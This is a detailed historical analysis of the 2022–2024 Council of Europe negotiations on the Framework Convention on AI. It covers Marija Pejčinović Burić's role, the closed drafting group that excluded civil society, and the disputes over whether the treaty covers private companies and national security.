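# Marija Pejčinović Burić and the negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, 2022–2024

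## The Secretary General, the committee and the countries that took part

The first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) has the formal title Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Government delegations negotiated it in the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) in Strasbourg from 2022 to March 2024. The Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider chaired the committee. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, was the treaty's main public advocate.

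The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, founded in 1949. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it, as do others such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, which can legislate for its members, the Council of Europe writes treaties that bind only those that ratify them. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights.

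A framework convention sets out general principles and gives each party a wide choice in how to carry them out. The Council of Europe (2024) points out in the AI treaty's Explanatory Report that parties must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government may rely on laws it already has. The negotiators had not settled on this form when they began, and until the spring of 2023 the committee's papers put the word "framework" in square brackets, which usually mark undecided wording.

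### What the Secretary General could do

Pejčinović Burić, a former foreign minister of Croatia, took office on 18 September 2019 and served a five-year term, which covered the whole negotiation. A week before she arrived, the Committee of Ministers, where the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies sit, had set up a first expert committee to look into an AI treaty.

The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, elects the Secretary General, who heads the organisation's staff and answers to the Committee of Ministers for their work. In a treaty negotiation, the Secretary General has a public platform and the support of a secretariat, but no vote. Pejčinović Burić could urge countries to join the talks and could present the treaty publicly, but only governments could settle disputed articles and decide when the treaty would open for signature.

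Her deputy, Bjørn Berge, described the same division of labour when he opened the committee's first meeting in Rome on 4 April 2022. In *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the staff would explain the work already done, while the delegates' task was to produce a text "that all our governments could agree to". He hoped for a new convention but could not promise a treaty, because the ministers had yet to decide.

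The secretariat's staff helped Schneider write the successive drafts and prepared the Explanatory Report. This was probably the most direct influence that Pejčinović Burić's side of the organisation had on the wording, though nothing in the committee's papers shows that she was personally involved. The committee's terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), provided for only one administrator and half a support post.

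### The committee and its chair

The CAI took over from the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which worked from September 2019 to the end of 2021. CAHAI examined whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute based partly on interviews, CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020 favoured a new binding convention over a non-binding text or a revision of older treaties. After a consultation in 2021, CAHAI delivered a paper that December on possible elements of the framework. These included a ban on AI applications that pose an unacceptable risk, a right to know that one is dealing with a machine, and a right to a remedy before a national authority.

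Most of these ideas went into the first draft that the CAI saw. At its first meeting, the CAI elected Schneider as chair and heard about the earlier work from its incoming vice-chair, Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, who had chaired CAHAI (Council of Europe, 2022).

The CAI's original mandate did not specify a binding treaty. The Committee of Ministers told it to set up an international negotiation and to deliver, by 15 November 2023, an "appropriate legal instrument" that was based on the Council of Europe's standards and "conducive to innovation". On 30 June 2022, the ministers specified that the instrument should be a legally binding convention or framework convention, focused on general principles and open to states outside the organisation. The aim of a treaty with members beyond Europe therefore came from the committee's instructions, not from Pejčinović Burić's speeches.

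Only member states could vote in the CAI, and each had one vote however many delegates it sent. But votes are a poor guide to influence here. The minutes of the final session, the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024), record that the committee "examined, discussed and approved" the draft, and give no count of votes. Hoxtell's interviewees told him that the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the United States dominated the negotiations, although neither could vote. Either could stay out of the finished treaty, which was a serious threat because the treaty was meant to have global reach.

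Schneider had more influence than the title "chair" implies, because he and the secretariat also drafted the text. They produced the "zero draft" of 2022, a starting text for discussion, and then a revised version dated 6 January 2023. The committee accepted the revision as a basis for work without endorsing its substance. When it decided to publish the text a month later, it asked for a notice saying that the chair and the secretariat had prepared it and that it did not reflect the outcome of the talks, according to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). The Council's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), the consolidated draft, uses an asterisk to mark each provision that Schneider and the secretariat had proposed but the committee had not yet discussed.

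The delegates re-elected Schneider for a second one-year term in April 2023. By January 2024 he was trying to conclude the negotiations. He asked delegations not to reopen the agreed passages, printed in black, and to seek compromises on those still in red, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024). He also defended the committee's decision to draft the text in a closed group of potential parties to the treaty.

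### Who took part

The Council of Europe's 46 member states were the voting members of the CAI. Russia was not among them because it had ceased to belong to the Council on 16 March 2022, less than three weeks before the committee first met.

Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States also attended as observer states, a formal status that non-members can hold in the Council of Europe as a whole. The EU took part in its own right. The Commission represented it, and the delegation included officials from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and its data protection supervisor. Other international organisations, including the OECD and UNESCO, also sent representatives. Sixty-eight civil society and industry representatives had observer status with the committee.

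Six other non-member states joined the negotiation: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Israel was the first of the six to take part, and the 2021 terms of reference already listed it, separately from the five observer states and under the same heading as the companies and campaign groups. It was therefore an observer to the committee but not an observer state of the Council of Europe. The Explanatory Report calls all eleven non-European participants "observer States", but Pejčinović Burić made the distinction in a 2023 speech at a United Nations side event. She named the five observer states and then added Israel separately, along with the EU, the OECD and UNESCO.

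Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiation, as the Council of Europe publicised, but five of them joined later than the others, which limits how much they can have shaped the text. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), the renewed mandate for 2024 and 2025, lists Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay alongside Israel, but the original mandate does not include those four. Australia gained its status on 13 December 2023, after the second reading had ended, so it could attend only the last two of the ten plenary meetings that produced the treaty.

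### Why the EU held back in 2022

The Commission had proposed the AI Act, a regulation covering AI across the EU, in April 2021. A year later the European Parliament and the EU's governments were still negotiating it. Schneider's zero draft covered many of the same subjects, which raised a legal problem because the EU's founding treaties allow only the Union to conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules. This includes rules still in preparation if their adoption is foreseeable.

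On 18 August 2022 the European Commission asked for authority to negotiate the convention on the EU's behalf. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)414* (2022) cited a "very significant overlap" between the planned convention and the EU's proposed AI Act. The Commission wanted the convention to be fully consistent with EU law and to include a clause letting EU states keep applying EU law among themselves.

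The EU would not negotiate until it had the authority to do so. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) records that at the CAI's September 2022 meeting, the EU delegation declared that neither the Commission nor any EU member state could take an official position on the zero draft, though they could ask questions about it. This left 27 of the 46 voting states without an official position on the text. According to *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, eight civil society organisations protested that the EU was in effect suspending its members' participation while it settled its internal affairs.

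Hoxtell reports from two interviews that Commission officials slowed the talks on purpose, because the AI Act was at a critical stage and the treaty must not conflict with it. This is compatible with the procedural explanation, since the Commission did need a mandate and also had good reason not to let the treaty text be settled before its own law. But the minutes support only the procedural explanation, and the evidence that the delay was deliberate rests on those interviews.

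The EU's governments took three months to agree on a negotiating mandate. Part of the difficulty was national security, an area where member states guard their own authority. In October the Czech presidency circulated two versions of the mandate that differed on this issue. The Council of the European Union adopted the final text, *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), on 21 November 2022. This Council is made up of national ministers from the EU's member states and is separate from the Council of Europe. Under the decision, the Commission would negotiate on matters within the Union's exclusive competence. Member states could still take part in the talks, but they were to support the Union's negotiator.

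The CAI had planned a plenary for 23 to 25 November 2022, two days after that decision. The committee's own list does not include it, and the next meeting listed after September is that of 11 to 13 January 2023. The change was clear to outsiders at the January meeting. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association with observer status, noted in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Commission's representatives "contributed actively". Even so, Hoxtell writes that serious negotiations began only in the spring of 2023, a year after the Rome meeting.

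### The timetable and the two forecasts

A "reading" in the chronology below is one complete passage through the draft, article by article.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4–6 April 2022 | First meeting of the CAI, in Rome |
| 30 June 2022 | Ministers' instruction to write a binding convention |
| 21 November 2022 | EU negotiating mandate |
| 6 January 2023 | Revised zero draft |
| 2 June 2023 | End of the first reading |
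| 7 July 2023 | Publication of the consolidated draft |
| 18 December 2023 | Text resulting from the second reading |
| 14 March 2024 | Final text agreed in the CAI |
| 17 May 2024 | Adoption by the Committee of Ministers |
| 5 September 2024 | Opening for signature, in Vilnius |

Pejčinović Burić made two public forecasts about these dates. In the first, in her 2023 United Nations speech, she said the organisation aimed to finalise the treaty "by mid-March of next year". The committee met that aim, finishing on 14 March 2024.

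The original deadline for the treaty was 15 November 2023, and in January and February of that year senior secretariat officials were still reminding the committee that negotiations should end by September. In April, delegates expressed concern in the Council of Europe's *5th Meeting, List of Decisions* (2023) about whether they could finish in time, and the renewed mandate moved the deadline to 30 April 2024. The treaty was finished comfortably before the new deadline and four months after the original one. This was a modest delay, given that the largest bloc of negotiators had spent the first autumn asking questions.

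Her second forecast, that states would sign in spring 2024, was wrong. The secretariat had hoped the treaty would be adopted in the first week of May, at a meeting to mark the organisation's seventy-fifth anniversary. The ministers adopted it on 17 May, still in spring. But on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), they agreed to open it for signature on 5 September, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. The signing ceremony took place thirteen days before Alain Berset succeeded Pejčinović Burić as Secretary General.

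## The decision to draft the text without civil society

From January 2023 to March 2024, only governments and the EU could sit in the drafting group, which worked on the treaty's wording in closed meetings. Campaign groups, companies and international organisations could comment on the text and speak in the plenary, the full meeting of the CAI, but they could not attend the drafting group's meetings, even as silent listeners. The committee settled this over two meetings, and accounts differ on whether it made any real decision at the first.

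### From the American proposal to the January decision

At its second meeting, on 21 to 23 September 2022, the CAI discussed how to organise the negotiation. According to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting, some delegations wanted a small drafting group, and wanted to describe the draft publicly only after they had agreed its main elements. Others preferred several parallel working groups, which sceptics thought too difficult to coordinate. The report does not name the countries on either side, but the ICC wrote after the following meeting that the United States had proposed a group made up solely of potential parties to the treaty, and that Canada and the United Kingdom had spoken in support.

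The EU and any state that might join the treaty counted as "potential parties". The United States and Israel therefore qualified, although neither had a vote in the committee. UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights did not, because they could not join the treaty.

The ICC maintains that the committee never formally approved the American motion in September, but that the minutes recorded it as approved. Euractiv, an EU politics news outlet, reported the same and cited anonymous sources who said that Washington had pressured the secretariat, which had a diplomatic interest in an American signature. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, quotes the passage in its article *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

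The official papers contradict the first of these claims. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, List of Decisions* (2022), dated the last day of the meeting, records that the committee set up a drafting group of potential parties, which would report to the plenary, and that it adopted the list of decisions before closing. Six weeks later the Bureau, the committee's small steering group, was planning the first drafting session. The Council of Europe's *2nd Bureau Meeting, Abridged Report* (2022) describes the drafting group's composition "as agreed by the Committee".

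The list of decisions is good evidence because it is the earliest document on the matter, although it came from the secretariat, whose record-keeping is in dispute. Probably nobody objected to the American proposal, the secretariat took silence for consent, and the delegates approved the list at the end of a three-day meeting without contesting the line on the proposal, which would explain both versions.

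The allegation of American pressure has weaker support. It rests on Euractiv's unnamed sources, and the ICC does not repeat it. The Bureau's report shows that Jan Kleijssen, one of the two directors overseeing the committee's work, visited the United States that autumn and met senior officials who were very interested in the treaty. But such visits are ordinary diplomacy, and the report records no discussion of the drafting group during this one.

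Before the January 2023 meeting, six observer organisations wrote to Schneider to complain and to ask for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to watch. The six were AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making; the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group; Homo Digitalis; Fair Trials; the Istanbul Bar Association; and the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations within the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) records that four member states, which it does not name, supported closer observation of the drafting. The ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the states that spoke in favour of drawing on outside expertise.

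Schneider answered that the committee had already decided, and asked the voting members whether they wished to revise that decision. This put the critics at a disadvantage, because they now had to win agreement to overturn the American proposal, when its supporters would otherwise have had to win agreement to adopt it. The United Kingdom and the EU suggested upholding the decision, and by the ICC's account the other countries unanimously agreed.

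Slovenia and Austria both belong to the EU, whose governments had committed two months earlier to supporting the Commission as their negotiator. That may be why the two countries' sympathy for the observers went no further. The EU had also suggested that the existing arrangements for consultation needed substantial revision, according to a letter on AlgorithmWatch's website in which civil society groups objected to the idea.

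Whatever happened in September, the exclusion was the committee's decision from January onwards. The voting states knew the objections and had an opportunity to reverse it, but chose not to.

### Why governments wanted a closed room

Officials justified a states-only group to Hoxtell by saying it would be faster, let governments speak more candidly to each other, and stop the leaks of national positions that were complicating the talks. Schneider himself made the argument about candour in February 2023. According to the Council of Europe's minutes, he said that delegates had to be able to take positions without being quoted in public, and that confidentiality was not meant to curtail transparency.

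This argument has some merit, because a government will find it harder to retreat from its opening position once the press has reported it. But the confidentiality rules also covered the plenaries, which the observers attended, so governments could have let them watch the drafting under the same rules. The case for exclusion depends on thinking that observers were more likely than governments to leak, and Schneider did not publicly say who had leaked.

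The argument that excluding civil society would speed up the drafting is harder to judge. The worst delay of 2022 came from the EU's wait for a mandate, which had nothing to do with observers. CAHAI, the CAI's predecessor, had worked with civil society throughout and still delivered its proposals on schedule. But CAHAI was listing options, and governments bargain harder over binding text.

Schneider also relied on that earlier work, telling the January meeting that civil society, academics and industry had been extensively involved in CAHAI and that his first draft had drawn on their contributions. The Bureau had already reasoned the same way in November 2022, when its British member, Blake Bower, asked what further consultation the committee should carry out. According to the Council of Europe's report, the Bureau preferred to concentrate on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the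 risks and impacts of AI systems. CAHAI had consulted widely, so the Bureau saw no need to consult again on the treaty. But CAHAI's consultation took place in 2021, before there was a draft to comment on.

### How the two levels worked

Schneider answered the critics with a two-level procedure. A plenary would precede and follow every meeting of the drafting group. At the first plenary, anyone could comment on a chapter and propose wording. The drafting group would then rewrite the chapter in private. Within a few days, everyone would receive the new text with reasons for the changes and could comment again, in writing and at the next plenary.

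The treaty's final clauses went through this process first. The drafting group worked on them in January 2023, and the plenary debated them in February, including how many signatures the treaty would need to enter into force. The plenary agreed on amendments, and the drafting group revised the clauses again at the same meeting. For a while, observers had the two opportunities that Schneider had promised.

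Outside organisations had less freedom to use the drafts beyond the meetings. In January the ICC had planned to share the text with its member companies as it developed. In February the secretariat raised the classification of the committee's documents from "restricted" to "confidential". Schneider blamed recent breaches, including references to the positions of particular delegations. He did not say who was responsible, but Euractiv's report on the American proposal fits his description, as does Statewatch's publication of governments' comments on the zero draft. Hoxtell found that the classification made it difficult for outside organisations to collect their members' views.

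The procedure changed in June 2023, when the committee asked the secretariat to arrange informal meetings of the drafting group. The Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) states that those outside the group could send written comments on the issues to be discussed, and that the results of the meetings would go to the plenary. The group met on 12 July and again on 6 and 7 September, but the next plenary did not open until 24 October, so Schneider's assurance of a plenary before and after every drafting session no longer held. By late January 2024, the group had held five informal meetings.

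The organisers made some effort to compensate. On 4 October Schneider and the Bureau briefed the delegations that had no seat in the drafting group and answered their questions. The Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) also announced that in December the drafting group would instead meet before the plenary, so that outsiders could respond to a finished text rather than comment before the drafting and then leave.

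This was a sensible reform, but the timetable greatly reduced its benefit. According to the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), the revised text of all eight chapters reached the committee only the day before the plenary session. The latest text for the January 2024 meeting, which opened on a Tuesday, went out the Friday before, and Schneider asked delegations to concentrate on it rather than bring new proposals. Hoxtell's interviewees complained that they had too little time to comment meaningfully. Civil society groups often repeated their written points aloud in the plenary to make sure someone had noticed them.

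### The objections

Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of CAIDP published the fullest criticism of the decision in Verfassungsblog, *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). They mainly argued that the Council of Europe was being inconsistent, because it was asking governments to make AI systems transparent and accountable, and had called in 2020 for democratic governance of AI, yet would now draft the rules in private. They contrasted this with CAHAI, where civil society had attended every meeting for two years. They also argued that the decision conflicted with the committee's terms of reference.

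They explained the closure partly by precedent. The organisation, they argued, had followed its Cybercrime Convention of 2001, a police cooperation treaty that they said governments had drafted shortly after the attacks of 11 September, when it should have followed the open revision of its data protection convention. The chronology is wrong, since the cybercrime negotiations began in 1997 and the draft was largely complete by the summer of 2001. The comparison still shows that the Council of Europe had no single tradition for either side to appeal to. Schneider described closed stages as established intergovernmental practice, while the critics could cite the data protection revision, a recent treaty negotiation on a closely related subject that included civil society.

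AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* was milder. It noted the exclusion and presented a joint statement by seven organisations as a way to reach the drafters anyway. The statement, Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), supported a global convention and asked the drafters to treat CAHAI's final paper as the minimum. The excluded groups had limited leverage because they wanted the treaty and, unlike the United States or the EU, could not threaten to stay out of it.

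By July the tone had hardened. *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), a joint letter published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), "deeply" regretted that states had excluded civil society and participants from within the Council of Europe. ECNL had a particular grievance because it represented the Conference of INGOs, which is part of the Council.

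The exclusion applied to everyone who could not join the treaty, including Microsoft and Meta, and observers still received successive drafts, though late. Some press coverage overstated the exclusion. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* linked it to groups that had campaigned against facial recognition, and reported that they would not see the final text before the plenary adopted it.

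Complaints continued until the final session, and they came from public bodies as well as campaigners. On 14 March 2024 the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), whose members are public bodies, made a statement of concern about the treaty's content and, in the words of the Council of Europe's minutes, "the manner of its examination". CAIDP joined the statement, and Equinet, a network of 48 national equality authorities, joined part of it. The next day Equinet (2024) issued its own critical observations, but described its members as well placed to support the treaty's implementation.

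### What outside groups obtained

Civil society influenced the treaty despite its exclusion from the drafting group. Hoxtell credits it in particular with the duty in Article 16 to assess the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with wording in the Explanatory Report on matters such as environmental impact assessments. Government officials also told him that civil society's arguments had affected their negotiating positions.

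The idea behind the first gain was already in the text before the drafting group first met. Schneider's zero draft of 2022 had a chapter on risk and impact assessment, and in November of that year the Bureau proposed a general obligation to carry out such assessments. Civil society may have helped to put the idea there through CAHAI, and later to keep it and develop it, since the plenary was still discussing proposals on the article in January 2024. ECNL's letter had asked for assessments that were mandatory and open to the public. Article 16 requires governments to have measures for assessing and reducing risks, but does not require them to publish the results.

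The outsiders achieved even less on the environment. The revised zero draft had an article on health and the environment, but the consolidated draft dropped it. Participants in the plenary proposed bringing it back in October 2023, and in January 2024 they raised the water and energy that AI systems consume. The final treaty has no such article. The passage in the Explanatory Report can guide a court or a government in reading the treaty, but it creates no obligation.

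Other criticisms made in the plenary had no visible effect. In December 2023 participants asked whether it was enough for the treaty to require measures that "seek to ensure" an outcome, rather than oblige governments to achieve it. They raised the phrase again in January, but it is still in Article 5, on protecting democratic institutions.

The treaty's sentences can rarely be traced to an outside organisation, because the minutes list the plenary's proposals without attributing them and use "delegations" for both observers and governments. The confidentiality that protected governments from being quoted also hides anything the observers achieved.

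### The Secretary General's account

No direct reply from Pejčinović Burić to the excluded organisations is known, but she described the drafting process in general terms several times. In the foreword to a Council of Europe brochure of March 2023, two months after the committee confirmed the closed group, she promised to address AI through a "multistakeholder approach" with civil society, business and academia.

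Pejčinović Burić made her most careful statement in a speech in Kranj, Slovenia, on 5 February 2024. In *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Pejčinović Burić, 2024), she listed the governments taking part in the negotiations, then said that input from "around 70" non-governmental organisations and private sector interests, and from other international organisations, was helping to make the text strong and balanced.

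The figure is accurate, since 68 such representatives had observer status, and "input" is a fair word for comments and speeches in the plenary. The committee also admitted thirteen new organisations between September 2022 and October 2023. But the number is weak evidence of how much they contributed. Hoxtell notes that companies' attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the draft of July 2023, because they could see that the treaty would not burden them. By the time Pejčinović Burić spoke, Schneider had already asked delegations to stop making new proposals.

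On 15 March 2024, the day after the committee finished, she went further, saying in a Council of Europe statement that the text struck the right balance "precisely because" it had benefited from the input of governments, experts, industry and civil society. Article 16 and the Explanatory Report suggest that the text did benefit to some extent, but the claim that this input produced the right balance is much harder to support. Governments made the final compromises among themselves, and ENNHRI and CAIDP had told the committee only the day before that they were unhappy with the result. She could fairly thank them for their work, but she also cited their participation as evidence of a balance that they disputed.

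At the signing in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, Pejčinović Burić called the treaty the result of "the open and inclusive approach by which it was drafted", according to the Council of Europe's announcement. This is a defensible description of the whole process since 2019. CAHAI worked with civil society from the start, the committee published two drafts and its minutes, and observers spoke at every stage of the plenary debate. CAIDP, one of the sharpest critics, writes in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* that it "worked closely" with the organisation on the treaty. The approach also included governments from outside Europe, which could sit in the drafting group without being members.

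But she was describing the drafting, the part of the process that the committee had closed. The same announcement is more precise a few lines later, where it lists the governments and the EU as the treaty's negotiators and adds that the private sector, civil society and academia "contributed as observers".

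## The disputes over private companies and national security

### Strict rules or wide membership

Throughout the talks, delegations had to choose between strict obligations that few countries would accept and looser ones that more could accept. This choice lay behind the two hardest disputes, over whether the treaty should cover private companies and AI used for national security. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* points out that human rights treaties with more rigid provisions often receive fewer ratifications.

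In 2020, CAHAI had leaned towards a framework convention, the looser kind of treaty. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the treaty and its drafts, lists the advantages CAHAI identified in its feasibility study. Such a convention would avoid fixing detailed rules too early, make states more willing to join, and be less likely to obstruct innovation.

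Schneider made a similar case in a 2024 essay that Hoxtell quotes. He argued that AI governance had to be binding but flexible, and that a treaty should rest on shared values such as human rights and democracy while letting each country fit its obligations into its own legal system. The negotiators left governments this flexibility. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, a government may carry out the treaty through existing laws, court decisions, official guidance or industry agreements.

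Civil society groups warned that such a treaty could be little more than a declaration of principles. AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and ECNL asked for outright bans on some uses of AI, independent oversight, and the primacy of international human rights law over national discretion. They got part of what they asked for. According to the European Commission, the final treaty requires each party to have an independent oversight mechanism, but it only calls for governments to assess whether they need any bans.

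Many EU governments sided with Schneider. Hoxtell names Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania, together with the Commission, as preferring wide membership to an ambitious text. A loose treaty would make little difference to them, because the AI Act would bind them anyway and complying with it would satisfy the treaty. It would matter more to people outside the EU, whom the AI Act would not protect.

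### The positions on private companies

Delegations debated whether the treaty should cover private companies only if a state opted in, or by default unless a state opted out.

According to Hoxtell's interviewees, the United States made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on public bodies and on companies acting for them. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, so the Biden administration had to stay within existing law, and its executive order on AI applied mainly to federal agencies. It could accept rules on contractors because Congress had already given the executive authority over them. The American negotiators insisted that Washington could sign only if the treaty had an opt-in.

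This legal explanation does not quite suffice, because an opt-out would also have let the United States keep its companies outside the treaty. To use one, however, it would have had to exempt them openly from a human rights agreement. Euractiv (2023), in *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty*, noted that an opt-in would spare a government the embarrassment of doing so, and Hoxtell makes the same point about the final text.

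The Commission replied that AI could threaten human rights whether a public body or a company used it, so a treaty covering only the public sector would be too limited. It also wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which covers both. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, a summary of press coverage from January 2024, adds that the Commission thought the American approach conflicted with international law. The ministers' instructions gave the EU some support by calling for an instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one that cuts across sectors. But the phrase does not mention companies, and Washington could read it as covering every field of government.

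Hoxtell names Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as backing the United States. In June 2023, Euractiv listed the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel as supporters, but not Japan. The law firm Akin Gump, in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, later listed all four countries and reported that they and the United States had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. Japan may have joined the group after June 2023, or Euractiv may have left it out.

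There is little written evidence on individual countries. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Statewatch leaked, Japan called the scope article "unclear and too broad" but did not ask the committee to exclude companies. As Statewatch observed, the British comments did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector, although several other delegations' comments did. The United Kingdom was the only one of Washington's reported allies with a vote, though Akin Gump wrongly described the whole group as observers.

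Pejčinović Burić's staff were also involved in this dispute. Euractiv reported that the secretariat had so far gone along with the American idea to secure a wide membership. An anonymous source suggested another motive, that the organisation hoped Washington would pay to promote the treaty, as it did for the Cybercrime Convention. The aim of wide membership is enough to explain the secretariat's position, because the ministers had told the committee to write a treaty that countries outside Europe could join.

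### How the scope clause changed

Accounts conflict on whether Schneider's zero draft of 2022 covered companies. Statewatch wrote that it applied only to AI systems operated by the public sector, but Stoyanova cites its Article 4 as covering both public and private actors. Delegations' comments on the draft support Stoyanova's account. Türkiye noted that provisions throughout the draft referred to the "public and private sectors", and the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission complained only that the stricter rules were limited to the public sector.

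The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), dated 6 January, had the same broad scope. Article 4 covered every stage in the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, whether "public or private actors" carried out the work.

The detailed duties were narrower. Article 5 required governments to ensure that AI informing official decisions was fully compatible with human rights, including when a private entity acted for them. For goods and services in essential areas such as health, housing, employment and finance, Article 8 required governments to ensure that the use of AI complied with any existing law that required companies to respect human rights. The early text therefore covered companies by default but would have added little to their existing obligations.

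The United States presented its opt-in clause at the plenary that ended on 2 June 2023. Under the wording that Euractiv published, the treaty would apply to AI systems used by a party or on its behalf. A party could declare, when joining or later, that it would go further, but without a declaration it would have no duties concerning other companies. The consolidated draft followed in July, and Stoyanova found that it no longer contained the phrase about public or private actors. It also omitted the terms "AI provider" and "AI user", which the earlier draft had defined broadly enough to include companies.

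By December the committee had three options for Article 3, which the Council of Europe (2023) published with the results of the second reading:

- Option A applied the treaty to any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried it out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them, and required each party to take "appropriate steps" to realise the treaty's aims in the private sector.
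- Option C had the same broad scope as option A, but a separate clause would have required governments only to address the risks from private entities "progressively".

All three options differed from the American clause of June, because each gave every party at least some responsibility for what companies did. The press continued to describe the dispute as one over an opt-in. The United States may still have been asking for its own clause in the closed drafting group, or reporters may have applied the term "opt-in" to option B.

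The Council of Europe's minutes of the January 2024 plenary list the treatment of public and private actors among the questions that delegations raised. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, the Commission offered an opt-out to meet American concerns, but the meeting reached no decision. The opt-out would have let the United States exempt its companies entirely.

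The final Article 3 combines parts of options B and C. The published text requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". According to the Explanatory Report, which Stoyanova quotes, these actors include companies working under a public contract and private providers of public services. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. This wording resembles option C's but omits "progressively", which would have allowed governments to postpone the work.

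Each party must also declare whether it will meet this duty by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

### Did the opt-in prevail?

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, which is accurate for the treaty's detailed rules but misleading about the treaty as a whole. The detailed rules, on matters such as transparency, remedies and risk assessment, extend to ordinary companies only if a government chooses to apply them. But Article 3 requires every party to do something about companies and to declare what it will do, whereas the American clause of June 2023 would have let a government join and do nothing about them. Hoxtell himself credits the Commission with obtaining the compulsory declaration.

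But the duty may not demand much. The Explanatory Report calls it binding, yet allows governments to fulfil it through administrative or voluntary measures, without new legislation. A government could probably comply by agreeing a voluntary code with its companies, if the code addressed the risks. Stoyanova reads the duty more broadly, comparing it with states' duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from harm by private parties. She also finds the two choices in the declaration hard to tell apart.

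How much protection people get from companies will therefore depend largely on what each government declares. Norway has chosen to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar declaration for the EU, which would rely on the AI Act and other EU law.

Hoxtell also credits the EU's resistance with securing coverage of companies that work for public bodies. This is doubtful, because the January 2023 draft already covered them, as did the American clause, and Hoxtell reports elsewhere that the United States accepted this from the start. The EU's achievement was instead the duty concerning all other companies.

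Campaigners had wanted much more. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (5 March 2024) asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and warned against giving companies "a free pass". ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, objected in *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* that a treaty that left out companies would hand them a blank cheque. Karine Caunes of CAIDP argued that most of the risks came from how the private sector designed and used AI.

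Some of the criticism came from public institutions. The EU's data protection supervisor, whose officials sat in the EU's delegation, called the text a missed opportunity, according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the treaty but, CAIDP reports, regretted that it did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent".

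The negotiators answered that flexibility would attract governments that were unwilling or politically unable to regulate their companies. The Commission had made much the same objections as the campaigners, but it accepted a weaker rule because it wanted the United States and others to join. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Assembly called on member states to apply the treaty's principles and obligations fully to private actors when they ratified. Article 3 allows them to do so, but nobody can compel them.

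### National security

On national security, the EU and the United States each took the reverse of their position on private companies. The Americans wanted wide coverage, and the EU's own law limited what its negotiators could accept.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses of AI but did not explicitly exempt national security. Member states objected, because the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each of them alone. The final AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses. The Commission likewise received no mandate to bring national security into the Council of Europe's treaty, according to Hoxtell. EU governments had their own seats in Strasbourg, but they had insisted on the exemption in the AI Act.

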